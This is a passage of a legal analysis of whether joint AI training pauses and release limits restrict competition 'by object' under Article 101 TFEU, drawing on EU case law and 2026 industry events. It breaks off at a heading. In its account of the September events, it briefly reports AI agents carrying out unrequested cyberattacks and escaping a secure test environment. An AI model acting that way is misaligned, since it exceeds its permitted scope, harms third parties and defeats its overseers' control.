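# Whether joint AI pauses and release limits restrict competition "by object" under EU law

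## Article 101 and why the "by object" label matters

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the main EU rule against agreements between companies that restrict competition. It covers price-fixing cartels and also agreements between rivals to produce less, invest less or develop a technology more slowly. It therefore covers two kinds of agreement that AI labs might make for safety. In a joint pause, labs agree to stop or slow training or development for a time. In a release limit, they agree to delay, narrow or withhold the release of models or capabilities.

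Whether a joint AI pause or release limit is lawful in the EU depends heavily on how an authority or court classifies it. Some agreements restrict competition "by object", meaning they are so harmful by nature that no one has to prove their effects on the market. Others restrict competition only "by effect", and an authority then has to show that they harmed competition or were likely to. The classification also determines which defences the labs can use.

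The European Commission, national competition authorities and national courts all apply Article 101, and the Court of Justice gives the final interpretation of it. The Court often answers questions from a national court, which then decides the case, so the Court's ruling can leave the outcome undecided. Before many judgments, an advocate general, a member of the Court who takes no part in the decision, delivers a non-binding opinion.

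### What the Article prohibits

Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices that can affect trade between Member States and have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". Its five examples include price fixing in point (a) and the sharing of markets or sources of supply in point (c). Point (b), the example closest to AI, covers arrangements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A shared ceiling on the computing power that labs use to train models would fit that wording, as would a common delay before release.

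However, an agreement that fits the wording of point (b) does not necessarily restrict competition by object. The five examples illustrate agreements with a restrictive object or effect, and the Treaty does not specify which examples fall into which category. Bergqvist, in *When Do Agreements Restrict Competition in EU Competition Law?*, concluded that very little can be drawn from the examples. In his account, the case law has produced patterns, with some practices restrictive by object and others requiring a detailed analysis of their effects, but no workable definition of the line between them.

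The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) define an undertaking as any entity engaged in an economic activity, regardless of its legal status or how it is financed. A lab that sells access to its models is therefore an undertaking even if a non-profit foundation controls it. Companies under the decisive influence of the same parent normally count as one undertaking, so Article 101 does not normally apply to a parent's orders to its own subsidiary. An association of undertakings is a body, such as a trade association or a sports league, through which undertakings of the same general type coordinate what they do on the market. Competitors include potential competitors, which are companies that could realistically enter the market within a short time. Two EU regulations on cooperation between companies set that time at no more than three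 years.

An agreement under Article 101 requires only a shared will to cooperate, not a signed contract. In April 2020, the clubs in Portugal's top football division reached such an agreement during a videoconference, and their league announced it in a press release the same day. That agreement led to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *CD Tondela and Others* (2026). A concerted practice is looser, in that rivals reach no agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition and then act accordingly on the market. Both concepts assume that each company must decide its own market policy independently. Article 101 does not apply to a lab that slows down entirely on its own initiative, because it has not coordinated with anyone.

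Article 101 also does not apply where national law requires the conduct or leaves the companies no room to compete. It still applies where a government only encourages the conduct. For example, the European Commission says that companies remain liable for any anticompetitive agreement they make after public authorities urge them to pursue a public policy goal through self-regulation.

Under Article 101(2), a prohibited agreement is "automatically void", so a lab could not go to court to hold another lab to a prohibited pause. The labs could also be fined. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and the parties do not gain the power to eliminate competition. The parties must prove that the agreement meets all these conditions. In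 *European Superleague Company* (2023), a case about the rules by which football's governing bodies controlled new competitions, the European Court of Justice required "convincing arguments and evidence" on every condition.

### Object and effect

Two worked examples in the Commission's guidelines show the difference. In the first, five recycling companies buy used mobile phones from many small collectors to extract the gold, silver and copper. Together they make 12% of all purchases. They agree on a maximum price per phone and tell each other about their talks with individual collectors. This is a buyers' cartel, and it restricts competition by object. The authority does not have to define the market or find out whether collectors were paid less, and the companies' share of purchases makes no difference.

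In the other example, 150 small retailers set up a joint purchasing scheme. Each must buy a minimum volume through it, amounting to roughly half of its total costs, but may buy more elsewhere. The scheme also affects prices, because it exists to obtain better ones, and its members hold 23% of the market, nearly twice the recyclers' share. The European Commission nevertheless does not treat it as a restriction by object, because the retailers buy together openly through a common body, whereas the recyclers went on buying separately and stopped competing on price. The Commission therefore looks at the scheme's effects. It finds the scheme unlikely to restrict competition, since two larger competitors, with 25% and 35% of the market, constrain the retailers, and the savings may well lower prices in the shops.

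Agreements that escape the object label can still breach Article 101. In another of the Commission's examples, two supermarket chains together hold 60% of the selling market and jointly buy products that make up about 80% of their variable costs. Their agreement is not a restriction by object, but it is likely to be one by effect, because two dominant sellers with nearly identical costs can easily align their shop prices. The Commission also doubts that Article 101(3) would exempt it. This agreement may well do more damage than the recyclers' cartel, so the object label, which describes how an authority must prove its case, is a poor guide to the amount of harm.

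To establish a restriction by effect, an authority compares competition under the agreement with the competition that would have existed without it. The agreement must have, or be likely to have, an appreciable adverse impact on price, output, quality, variety or innovation, and the parties' market power is an important factor. For a joint pause, the authority would have to work out which models the labs would otherwise have built, when they would have built them, and what customers lost because of the delay.

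The law does not demand that exercise in every case, because for certain agreements the answer is already known. Advocate General Michal Bobek explained why in 2019 in *Budapest Bank*, a case about Hungarian banks that had agreed on a uniform fee for card payments. According to Wolters Kluwer's *AG Bobek’s opinion in Budapest Bank*, he saw no difference in nature between restrictions by object and by effect. The distinction is procedural and determines what kind of analysis the authority carries out. Where experience shows that a category of agreement regularly pushes prices up and output down, proving it again each time would be redundant. The authority still has to look at the agreement's setting, but only as "a basic reality check". Bobek compared this to identifying a fish. If something looks and smells like a fish, one can assume it is one without dissecting it, unless it has an odd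 feature, such as having no fins or smelling like a lily.

Hausfeld's *Restrictions of competition by object*, a law firm's note on the same case, points out that an object case usually takes fewer resources and less time, and that findings of restriction by effect are much less common in practice. This gives authorities an incentive to stretch the "object" category. The leading judgment against doing so is the European Court of Justice's *Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB) v European Commission* (2014), which concerned a French bank card system with 148 members. The system had introduced fees for banks that issued many cards but did little to sign up merchants. The Commission found that the fees had both an anticompetitive object and anticompetitive effects, and the lower EU court upheld its decision. On appeal, the Court of Justice insisted that "object" be read strictly. It reasoned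 that otherwise the Commission would escape the duty to prove the effects of agreements that nobody had shown to be harmful by nature.

The "by object" label also removes a protection for small companies. An agreement between competitors normally falls outside Article 101(1) if their combined share does not exceed 10% on any market it affects, because they are too small to restrict competition appreciably. This threshold does not protect restrictions by object. It would hardly help the largest AI labs anyway, but it might matter for an agreement among a few minor ones.

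### The Wouters exception

Article 101(1) has an exception that does not appear in its text. It originated in the case of two Dutch lawyers, Wouters and Savelbergh, who wanted to enter into partnership with the accountancy firms Arthur Andersen and Price Waterhouse. The Netherlands Bar refused because its 1993 regulation allowed lawyers to form partnerships with notaries, tax consultants and patent agents, but not integrated partnerships with accountants. According to the European Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *The Netherlands rules prohibiting multi-disciplinary partnerships between members of the Bar* (2002), the Bar was an association of undertakings, and its ban restricted competition because clients could not get legal and accounting services from a single firm. The Court still upheld the ban. Dutch lawyers had to be independent, avoid conflicts of interest and observe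 strict secrecy, while accountants, whose job is to certify accounts, had no comparable duty of secrecy. The Bar was entitled to think that no less restrictive rule would be enough, even though some other Member States allowed such partnerships. A court applying the exception today asks whether the agreement pursues a legitimate public-interest objective that is not itself anticompetitive, and whether the restriction is inherent in means that are genuinely necessary to reach that objective. The restriction must also be proportionate, so it must go no further than necessary and, in particular, must not eliminate all competition. The Court puts the burden of proof on the party that relies on the exception.

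Lawyers distinguish this from the rule on ancillary restraints, which deals with a restriction inside a wider arrangement that is itself lawful. A joint purchasing scheme, for instance, may forbid its members to join a competing scheme if double membership would jeopardise the way it works. The restriction must be proportionate and objectively necessary, which the European Commission takes to mean that the wider cooperation would be impossible without it, not just harder or less profitable. The rule could matter for AI labs where a promise to hold back a model forms part of a larger joint project, but it does not cover a promise to pause made on its own.

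### The order of the questions

Put together, these rules form a decision tree.

1. Is there an agreement, a decision by an association of undertakings or a concerted practice that may affect trade between Member States? If not, Article 101 does not apply.
2. Does the arrangement restrict competition by object? If so, go straight to question 4.
3. If it does not, does it restrict competition by effect? If there is no such effect, the arrangement is lawful under Article 101. If there is one, the parties can invoke the Wouters exception. Where they succeed, the arrangement falls outside Article 101(1) and the inquiry ends. Where they fail, go to question 4.
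4. Can the parties prove that the arrangement meets the conditions of Article 101(3)? If they can, it is lawful despite the restriction. If they cannot, Article 101 prohibits it and it is void.

The "by object" label matters at question 2. If labs' agreement restricts competition by object, they never reach question 3 and lose both arguments available there. They cannot defend the agreement by showing that the market went on much as before, and they cannot rely on Wouters, which the Court has ruled out for restrictions by object. Article 101(3) remains available either way, but the parties must show gains such as better products or technical progress, and that consumers receive a fair share of those gains. By consumers, the European Commission means the parties' customers and later purchasers. Under Wouters, the Dutch Bar could instead point to the independence of lawyers, a non-economic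 public interest. Wouters would therefore be a more natural fit for labs that pause to protect the public at large.

A competition authority can find that an agreement restricts competition both by object and by effect. The Hungarian authority did this in the card case, and the banks disputed its power to do so. Hausfeld recounts that the Court of Justice allowed it in 2020, provided the authority says which evidence supports which finding. An authority investigating a joint pause can therefore argue effects as a fallback, and labs that defeat the "by object" label may have to start again at question 3.

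## The pauses and limits that AI labs have proposed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) puts this down to distrust, since no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Later proposals try to solve this by having labs commit to each other and check each other's compliance. This matters for competition law because a lab that stops only if its rivals stop is no longer deciding alone.

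### Alaga and Schuett's evaluation-triggered pause

The most developed design comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who published it as *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023. It is an evaluation-triggered pause, and Felstead describes it in five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
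3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause development of similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to mitigate it.
5. Work resumes once defined safety thresholds are met.

Suppose one lab's model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. That lab would stop work on the model, and any rival building a similar model would stop too, even if the rival's own model had never failed a test. The third step is the hard one for competition law because one company's test result holds back another company's product.

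The scheme comes in several versions, and the legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. In the voluntary version, each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In another, the labs sign a formal agreement to pause. In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Under US law, Felstead sees little risk in voluntary pausing and a serious risk in a formal agreement. He finds the shared auditor easier to defend, although the labs' commitments still work like a joint restraint.

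He also points out that a pause is more likely to hold if the labs commit to it, notify each other, allow verification and face consequences for defecting, but that these features are also good evidence of an agreement and its terms. His cleanest solution is a statute that obliges developers to stop at specified thresholds, because complying with it would not be a conspiracy.

### From the June essay to the November delay

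In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the lab that makes the Claude models, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, where an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic thought that one lab pausing alone would achieve little beyond changing which lab was in front.

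*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July more than a thousand employees of AI labs also asked for a mechanism to pace development. That month, US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to give AI labs antitrust exemptions for safety work. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

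On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. His plan had three steps:

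- **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever other labs did.
- **Coordination within democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

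Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training, but a limit on the rate of progress still restrains what each lab develops. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026, Associated Press), he asked the US government to mediate or at least enable the discussions, and to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

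The heads of three rival labs replied in public on the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Two days later, Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.

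On 15 September OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Lehane did not expect to need a waiver. Lehane cited US airlines, which may share sensitive information for safety purposes, and official US guidance that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. Both precedents concern sharing information rather than rivals agreeing to develop their products more slowly, so they support some safety talks much better than a joint pause.

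Three days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable, and they want an injunction and triple damages. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

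The plaintiffs allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. A US ruling would not bind a European authority, but Article 101 raises the same threshold question of whether public statements can amount to joint conduct.

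Some of the slowdown that followed was internal. In late September, OpenAI said its agents had escaped a secure test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time, according to a headline carried alongside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. These reported terms fall far short of a pause. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Government encouragement does not exempt a joint text signed by competitors from Article 101.

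Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The labs did not get the exemption, and the Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", echoing critics who suspect them of protecting their own position.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic also limited its own releases, holding back new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei called the company's steps voluntary and unilateral. He wrote that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposed legislation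 that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. This moves the plan away from private coordination and towards rules that would bind every lab.

### What European officials have said

European officials have said more about competition in AI than about a joint pause. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, planned to meet the heads of Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in California in March, according to PYMNTS's *EU Competition Chief to Press Big Tech on AI Power* (2026). The stated concern was how dominant technology companies were positioning themselves in the AI market. According to MLex (2026), she argued at a forum in Brussels in June that digital regulation and competition enforcement were needed "to ensure that innovation remains open to all", and she wanted new entrants to be able to challenge incumbents.

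The most relevant remarks came on 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay and one day before the lawsuit. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer said competition in AI mitigates risk and also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

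The case for a joint pause is harder to make if competition reduces the risks of AI, because Amodei and others argue that commercial rivalry increases them. But an official's remark is a sign of enforcement policy and does not determine how any agreement is classified. The labs asked only Washington for a waiver, and the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

The EU already regulates the labs individually. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models, protect them against cyberattack, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Constantin points out that much of what Amodei proposed was therefore already binding in Europe. A lab that holds back a model to meet these duties is acting independently. The duties listed do not require it to agree a common pace with its rivals, so they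 would not shield such an agreement from competition law.

### Where unilateral conduct ends

In *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers, the Court of Justice explained that a company's duty to decide independently still lets it adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or what it expects them to do. But the company may not have direct or indirect contact with them that is meant to influence their conduct or that reveals to them how it has decided to act. It makes no difference that the labs made their statements in California, because the Court applies EU competition law to conduct that companies implement in the EU or that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects there, and the labs sell their models to European customers.

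On this test, several of the 2026 events appear unilateral. OpenAI paused its training after its agents escaped. Anthropic let evaluators in and later delayed its own model, without making either step conditional on a rival's conduct. Another lab could copy these steps without breaching Article 101. Amodei calls such imitation a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and attracts staff because of it, which gives competitors a reason to follow. If the labs only imitate one another in this way, each is still responding to the market independently.

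#### Public signalling

A company can also coordinate with its rivals through public statements. The Commission investigated this in *Container Shipping*, which ended in 2016 with commitments from fourteen shipping lines. The lines had regularly announced rate increases on their websites and in the trade press, giving the amount and planned date of each. Customers learned little because the announcements left out the full price and did not bind the lines. The Commission was concerned that a line could announce an increase, see whether its rivals did the same, and withdraw it with little loss if they did not.

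The lines agreed to stop making these announcements. Any prices they published would have to show the main elements of the total, bind the lines as maximum prices, and appear no more than 31 days before taking effect. The Commission accepted these terms without finding an infringement, so the case indicates its concerns but does not establish that the practice was unlawful.

The Court had been more lenient in *Wood Pulp* (1993), where producers announced their prices to customers each quarter. It held that the announcements did not in themselves reduce each producer's uncertainty about what the others would do. It also held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation.

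Anthropic's June statement resembles the shipping announcements in one respect. The company described what it would do if its rivals acted in a certain way but remained free to change its mind, which is more useful to a rival than to a customer, who cannot plan around a pause that may never happen. But Anthropic gave no date or length for the pause, whereas the shipping lines published precise figures. Anthropic was also contributing to a public debate about what governments should do. The November delay was much more specific, but Anthropic had already decided on it and did not make it conditional on anyone else. A statement that was both specific and conditional, such as a promise to delay a named model by three months if two named rivals did the same, would look far more like an invitation to coordinate.

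#### Matching pledges

An invitation becomes more serious once a competitor accepts it. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system messaged travel agencies about a cap on online discounts. The Court held that a national court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it to the authorities or produced other evidence against the presumption. Silence could therefore count as acceptance, and three heads of labs did more than stay silent after Amodei's essay.

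The labs' best argument is that they never made clear what they accepted. Altman's firmest promise was to admit evaluators, which does not in itself reduce what OpenAI develops or sells. Agreeing that the industry should "pace the frontier" is vaguer than accepting a cap on discounts, since nobody named a rate of progress, a ceiling on computing power or a release date. On the public statements alone, it is doubtful that the labs agreed to slow down. Later conduct could change that. If the labs began to delay comparable models by similar periods, an authority would ask whether their own safety incidents or the September exchange explained the pattern.

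#### Talks behind closed doors

The private talks that Lehane disclosed may be more serious. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), Dutch mobile operators had met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The Court held that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. Once an authority proves that competitors coordinated, the Court also presumes that those still active on the market take account of what they learned, unless they prove otherwise.

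The subject of the talks therefore matters more than their number. Labs that tell each other how an attacker bypassed a safeguard share technical knowledge that each can use while still deciding alone when to train and release its models. If they tell each other when they will start their next training run, or how long they would hold back a model, they remove uncertainty about a central part of how they compete. Lehane described the aim as prioritising safety, which could cover either kind of conversation.

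This also affects the evaluation-triggered pause, even in its voluntary version. A lab that privately notifies its rivals of a failed test may reveal that it has stopped work on a model. If the rivals then stop too, an authority could argue that the notice and the response form a concerted practice, although nobody promised anything. The labs could reduce that risk by limiting the notice to the danger and leaving out their own plans.

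Separate contracts with a shared auditor would not necessarily make the labs' decisions independent either. If each lab signs knowing that its rivals have accepted the same duty to pause, the labs are coordinating through the auditor. The auditor could be liable too. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels of chemical producers, even though it did not trade in those markets itself.

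## How the Court of Justice decides that an agreement restricts competition by object

Once an authority has established that labs coordinated, it has to decide whether their agreement restricts competition by object. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) gave the fullest recent statement of the test in *European Superleague Company*, the football case usually called *Super League*. Under paragraph 165 of that judgment, the authority examines the agreement's content, economic and legal context, and objectives, then decides whether together they reveal "a sufficient degree of harm" to competition. The Court returned to the test in April 2026 in *CD Tondela*.

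### The three-part test

The content is what the parties have promised to do. In a release limit, it would include which models the labs hold back, for how long, and the conditions for releasing them. The context covers the nature of the products and the real conditions in which the market works. For the objectives, the authority must look under paragraph 167 at the "objective aims" that the conduct pursues "from a competition standpoint", which may differ from what the parties privately hoped to achieve. If rivals agree to close a third of their factories, the objective aim is to reduce capacity, even if the directors only wanted to save their companies from bankruptcy.

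The classification then depends on the degree of harm. In paragraph 163, the Court's main examples were cartels that fix prices, limit production capacity or allocate customers, because they tend to raise prices or reduce supply. Paragraph 164 adds conduct that may be less harmful but can still have an anticompetitive object, such as agreements that shut competitors out of a market and certain decisions by associations of undertakings. The authority must explain precisely why the conduct is harmful enough to be a restriction by object.

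The Court reads the concept of "object" strictly. Restriction by object and restriction by effect are separate grounds for the same prohibition, and an authority needs no special reason to consider object first. Lichtenberg (2024), in *International Skating Union, European Super League and Royal Antwerp*, describes restrictions by object as an exception to restrictions by effect, but in paragraph 161 of *Super League* the Court denied that they are an exception.

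Monti (2024), in *The Object Identity*, argued that the test combines two methods that fit together badly. One is a rule that certain types of agreement are restrictive by object. The other is a standard that requires the authority to study each agreement in its economic setting, which comes close to analysing effects. In his view, the Court invites authorities to use both at once. As a result, object cases are not always short. The Commission's decision in *Lundbeck*, which concerned payments to generic drug makers to delay entering the market, ran to more than 400 pages.

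Monti also describes a disagreement over whether finding a restriction by object requires experience with similar agreements. In paragraph 76 of *Budapest Bank* (2020), the Court required "sufficiently reliable and robust experience" to conclude that an agreement is harmful by its very nature. Advocate General Athanasios Rantos later argued against such a requirement because it would stop authorities from recognising new kinds of harmful agreement. Monti finds this objection somewhat exaggerated, since an authority would only have to first examine the effects in a few similar cases.

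Joint AI pauses are too new for any authority to have experience of them. If the Court requires experience with that exact kind of agreement, an authority would have to analyse the effects of the first joint pause it investigated. It could skip that analysis and find a restriction by object if experience with limits on output in general is enough.

### The French bank cards

*Cartes Bancaires*, the 2014 judgment on the French bank card system, shows how much an authority has to establish. The main French banks had set up the system in 1984 so that a card from one member would work in the shops and cash machines of all the others. Members did two kinds of work. They issued cards to customers, and they signed up merchants and ran cash machines, which bankers call acquiring. In December 2002 the group notified the Commission of three new charges. Canapa (2016), in *Groupement des Cartes Bancaires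 (referral to the General Court)*, gives most of the amounts:

- A bank paid up to €11 per card if its share of the system's acquiring was less than half its share of the issuing. The group distributed the money among members that did not have to pay.
- A new member paid €50,000 to join and €12 for each active card it issued in its first three years. It paid more if it then tripled its number of cards by the sixth year.
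- A "dormant" member, which had done little before the reform, paid a fee per card if its share of issuing rose to more than three times its earlier share of the system's business.

A newcomer that issued 100,000 active cards in its first three years would therefore owe €1.25 million under the second charge alone.

The group said it wanted to prevent free-riding. A card is useful only if shops accept it, so a bank that issues cards without signing up shops benefits from work that other banks have paid for. The Commission rejected this explanation, pointing out that the second and third charges penalised banks for having issued too few cards in the recent past, which did not encourage anyone to sign up shops. It also had planning documents, seized during inspections, which in its view showed that the main members wanted to impede newcomers, protect their own revenue and limit the fall in card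 prices. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, agreed in 2012 that the charges had an anticompetitive object, because newcomers had to either pay or issue fewer cards.

The European Court of Justice overturned that finding. It accepted that the General Court had explained why the charges could restrict competition (paragraph 69). But the General Court had not explained why the restriction was harmful enough to be one by object, and the degree of harm is "the essential legal criterion" (paragraph 57). An agreement that can restrict competition therefore does not necessarily restrict it by object.

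The context helped the banks. The General Court had considered only the market for issuing cards, but the Court of Justice held in paragraph 78 that the context can extend beyond the market in which the alleged restriction occurs. Issuing cards and signing up merchants (acquiring) depended on each other, because shops would not join the system without enough cardholders and customers would not want a card that few shops accepted. The charges were meant to produce a certain ratio between the two. According to paragraph 75, the General Court could infer from this at most that the group wanted a financial contribution from members who benefited from other members' efforts to sign up merchants. The Court of Justice did not regard that object as harmful by nature, and noted that the General Court had itself called the prevention of free-riding a legitimate objective.

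The Court conceded in paragraph 80 that the fees might still keep newcomers out. But establishing this required studying the level of the fees and the difficulty of signing up merchants, which is an analysis of effects.

The Court also rejected the General Court's comparison with a 2008 case about the Irish beef industry. In that case, the ten principal processors had arranged to encourage some of them to leave the market, so as to cut processing capacity by about a quarter. The French charges encouraged banks not to issue more than a certain number of cards, but their purpose was to balance the two sides of the system rather than to remove excess capacity.

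The banks' victory was limited. Under paragraph 70, an agreement with a legitimate aim, such as preventing free-riding, can still have an anticompetitive object, but the authority must establish that object.

The case then went back to the General Court, which upheld the Commission's decision again on 30 June 2016, this time because of the measures' effects. Canapa explains that the charges raised newcomers' costs, so they would have to charge more for their cards or issue fewer of them. This reduced the competitive pressure on some of the established banks. The General Court also refused an exemption under Article 101(3) and found no risk that free-riding would reduce the members' investments. It ruled for the banks on one small point, striking out the part of the Commission's order that forbade future measures with a similar "object", because the measures at issue did not have an anticompetitive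 object.

The free-riding argument therefore helped the banks on the question of object but failed under Article 101(3). In 2014 the Commission had to establish the object, and the argument gave the charges a plausible aim other than keeping newcomers out. Under Article 101(3) the banks bore the burden of proof and could not show that the free-riding problem was real. Labs might likewise avoid a finding of restriction by object by offering a plausible safety rationale, but later have to prove the danger with evidence.

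### Football's rules on new competitions

In *Super League* the Court did find that rules restricted competition by object, but those rules were quite unlike a limit on output. FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, required any new international club competition to have their approval. Clubs that joined an unapproved competition risked exclusion from every FIFA and UEFA competition, and their players risked a ban from club and national-team matches. According to Lichtenberg, clubs including Barcelona, Real Madrid, AC Milan and Manchester City had set up a company to run a rival league. The company challenged the rules before a court in Madrid, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

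Football competitions depend on sporting merit and a shared calendar, so the Court accepted that common rules, including approval rules, are legitimate in principle, as are sanctions to enforce them. But FIFA and UEFA also organise competitions and sell the rights to them, so they were deciding whether their own rivals could enter the market. The Court identified this as a conflict of interest (paragraph 133).

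In paragraph 151, the Court limited how a body in that position may use such a power. Its criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, and accessible before it applies them. It may not demand more of a rival competition than of its own, or set conditions that are practically impossible for a rival to meet. Its penalties must be proportionate to the nature, duration and seriousness of the breach. Its procedure, including the time limits for a decision, must not keep rivals out.

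According to the Madrid court, FIFA and UEFA's rules had no such criteria, and the Court of Justice classified the rules as a restriction by object for that reason. Without criteria, FIFA and UEFA could exclude any competitor, even an equally efficient one, or at least hold back competitions with a new format. Clubs and players would then lose the chance to take part in those competitions, and spectators the chance to watch them. The penalties strengthened the barrier, because a rival league needs clubs and players. In paragraph 175, the Court accepted that the special nature of football supports having approval rules, but held that football's special nature cannot justify the lack of criteria. It concluded in paragraph 178 that the object of such rules is to prevent competition.

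The Court reached the same result that day in *International Skating Union v European Commission and Others* (2023). The skating federation also ran its own competitions and could ban athletes for life if they competed in an event it had not authorised. The Court saw no specific objective that verifiably justified the federation's rules.

Both cases concern a governing body's power over other companies' entry to a market, and in neither had competitors promised to produce less, which limits their relevance to AI labs. If the leading labs set up a body to decide whether other developers could release a model, clear and neutral criteria would matter a great deal, and their absence could be enough for the Court to find a restriction by object. If the labs only limit their own output, such criteria help them much less. The Court regards limits on production capacity as harmful because they reduce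 supply, and a limit with transparent criteria can reduce supply just as much as one without.

### Why Wouters is unavailable after an object finding

In *Super League* (paragraph 186) and *International Skating Union* (paragraph 113), the Court also ruled out the Wouters exception for restrictions by object. Lichtenberg calls this one of the most striking aspects of the skating judgment.

In *Super League*, the Court gave two reasons why the *Wouters* exception does not cover agreements that restrict competition by object. First, it had already held, at least implicitly, that the exception does not cover conduct that by its very nature breaches Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and it interprets Articles 101 and 102 consistently. Second, neither a legitimate objective nor the lack of any intention to restrict competition is decisive under Article 101(1). Companies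 could largely avoid that principle if they could rely on the same objective under *Wouters* after their agreement was found to restrict competition by object.

The exception still covers conduct that merely has the inherent effect of restricting competition. One of the Court's examples is the Olympic anti-doping rules, which treat the steroid nandrolone as doping when it exceeds a set level in an athlete's body. This limit restricts athletes' freedom and may reduce competition between them, but it also protects their health and the fairness of the sport.

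A court must therefore decide whether an agreement restricts competition by object before it considers Wouters. It may not use the proportionality of a pause as a way to protect the public to decide that classification. If the agreement does restrict competition by object, then under paragraph 187 it can be justified only under Article 101(3), whose conditions the Court describes as more stringent.

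Monti thinks the Court made a mistake. He argues that if an association has the task of protecting a public interest, that task is part of the economic and legal context and belongs in the object analysis. He would have preferred the Court to say that a particularly severe restriction, such as fixing members' prices, is a disproportionate way to protect the public. He also considers the Dutch Bar's ban in *Wouters* a clear restriction by object.

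The Court still cites *Wouters* as good law, so it presumably regards the Bar's ban as a restriction by effect only. This is mildly encouraging for labs because it suggests that even a flat ban agreed within a profession is not always a restriction by object. But this inference doesn't show why the Bar's ban was not one, and it remains disputed whether a legitimate aim can prevent an object finding.

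### What intention proves

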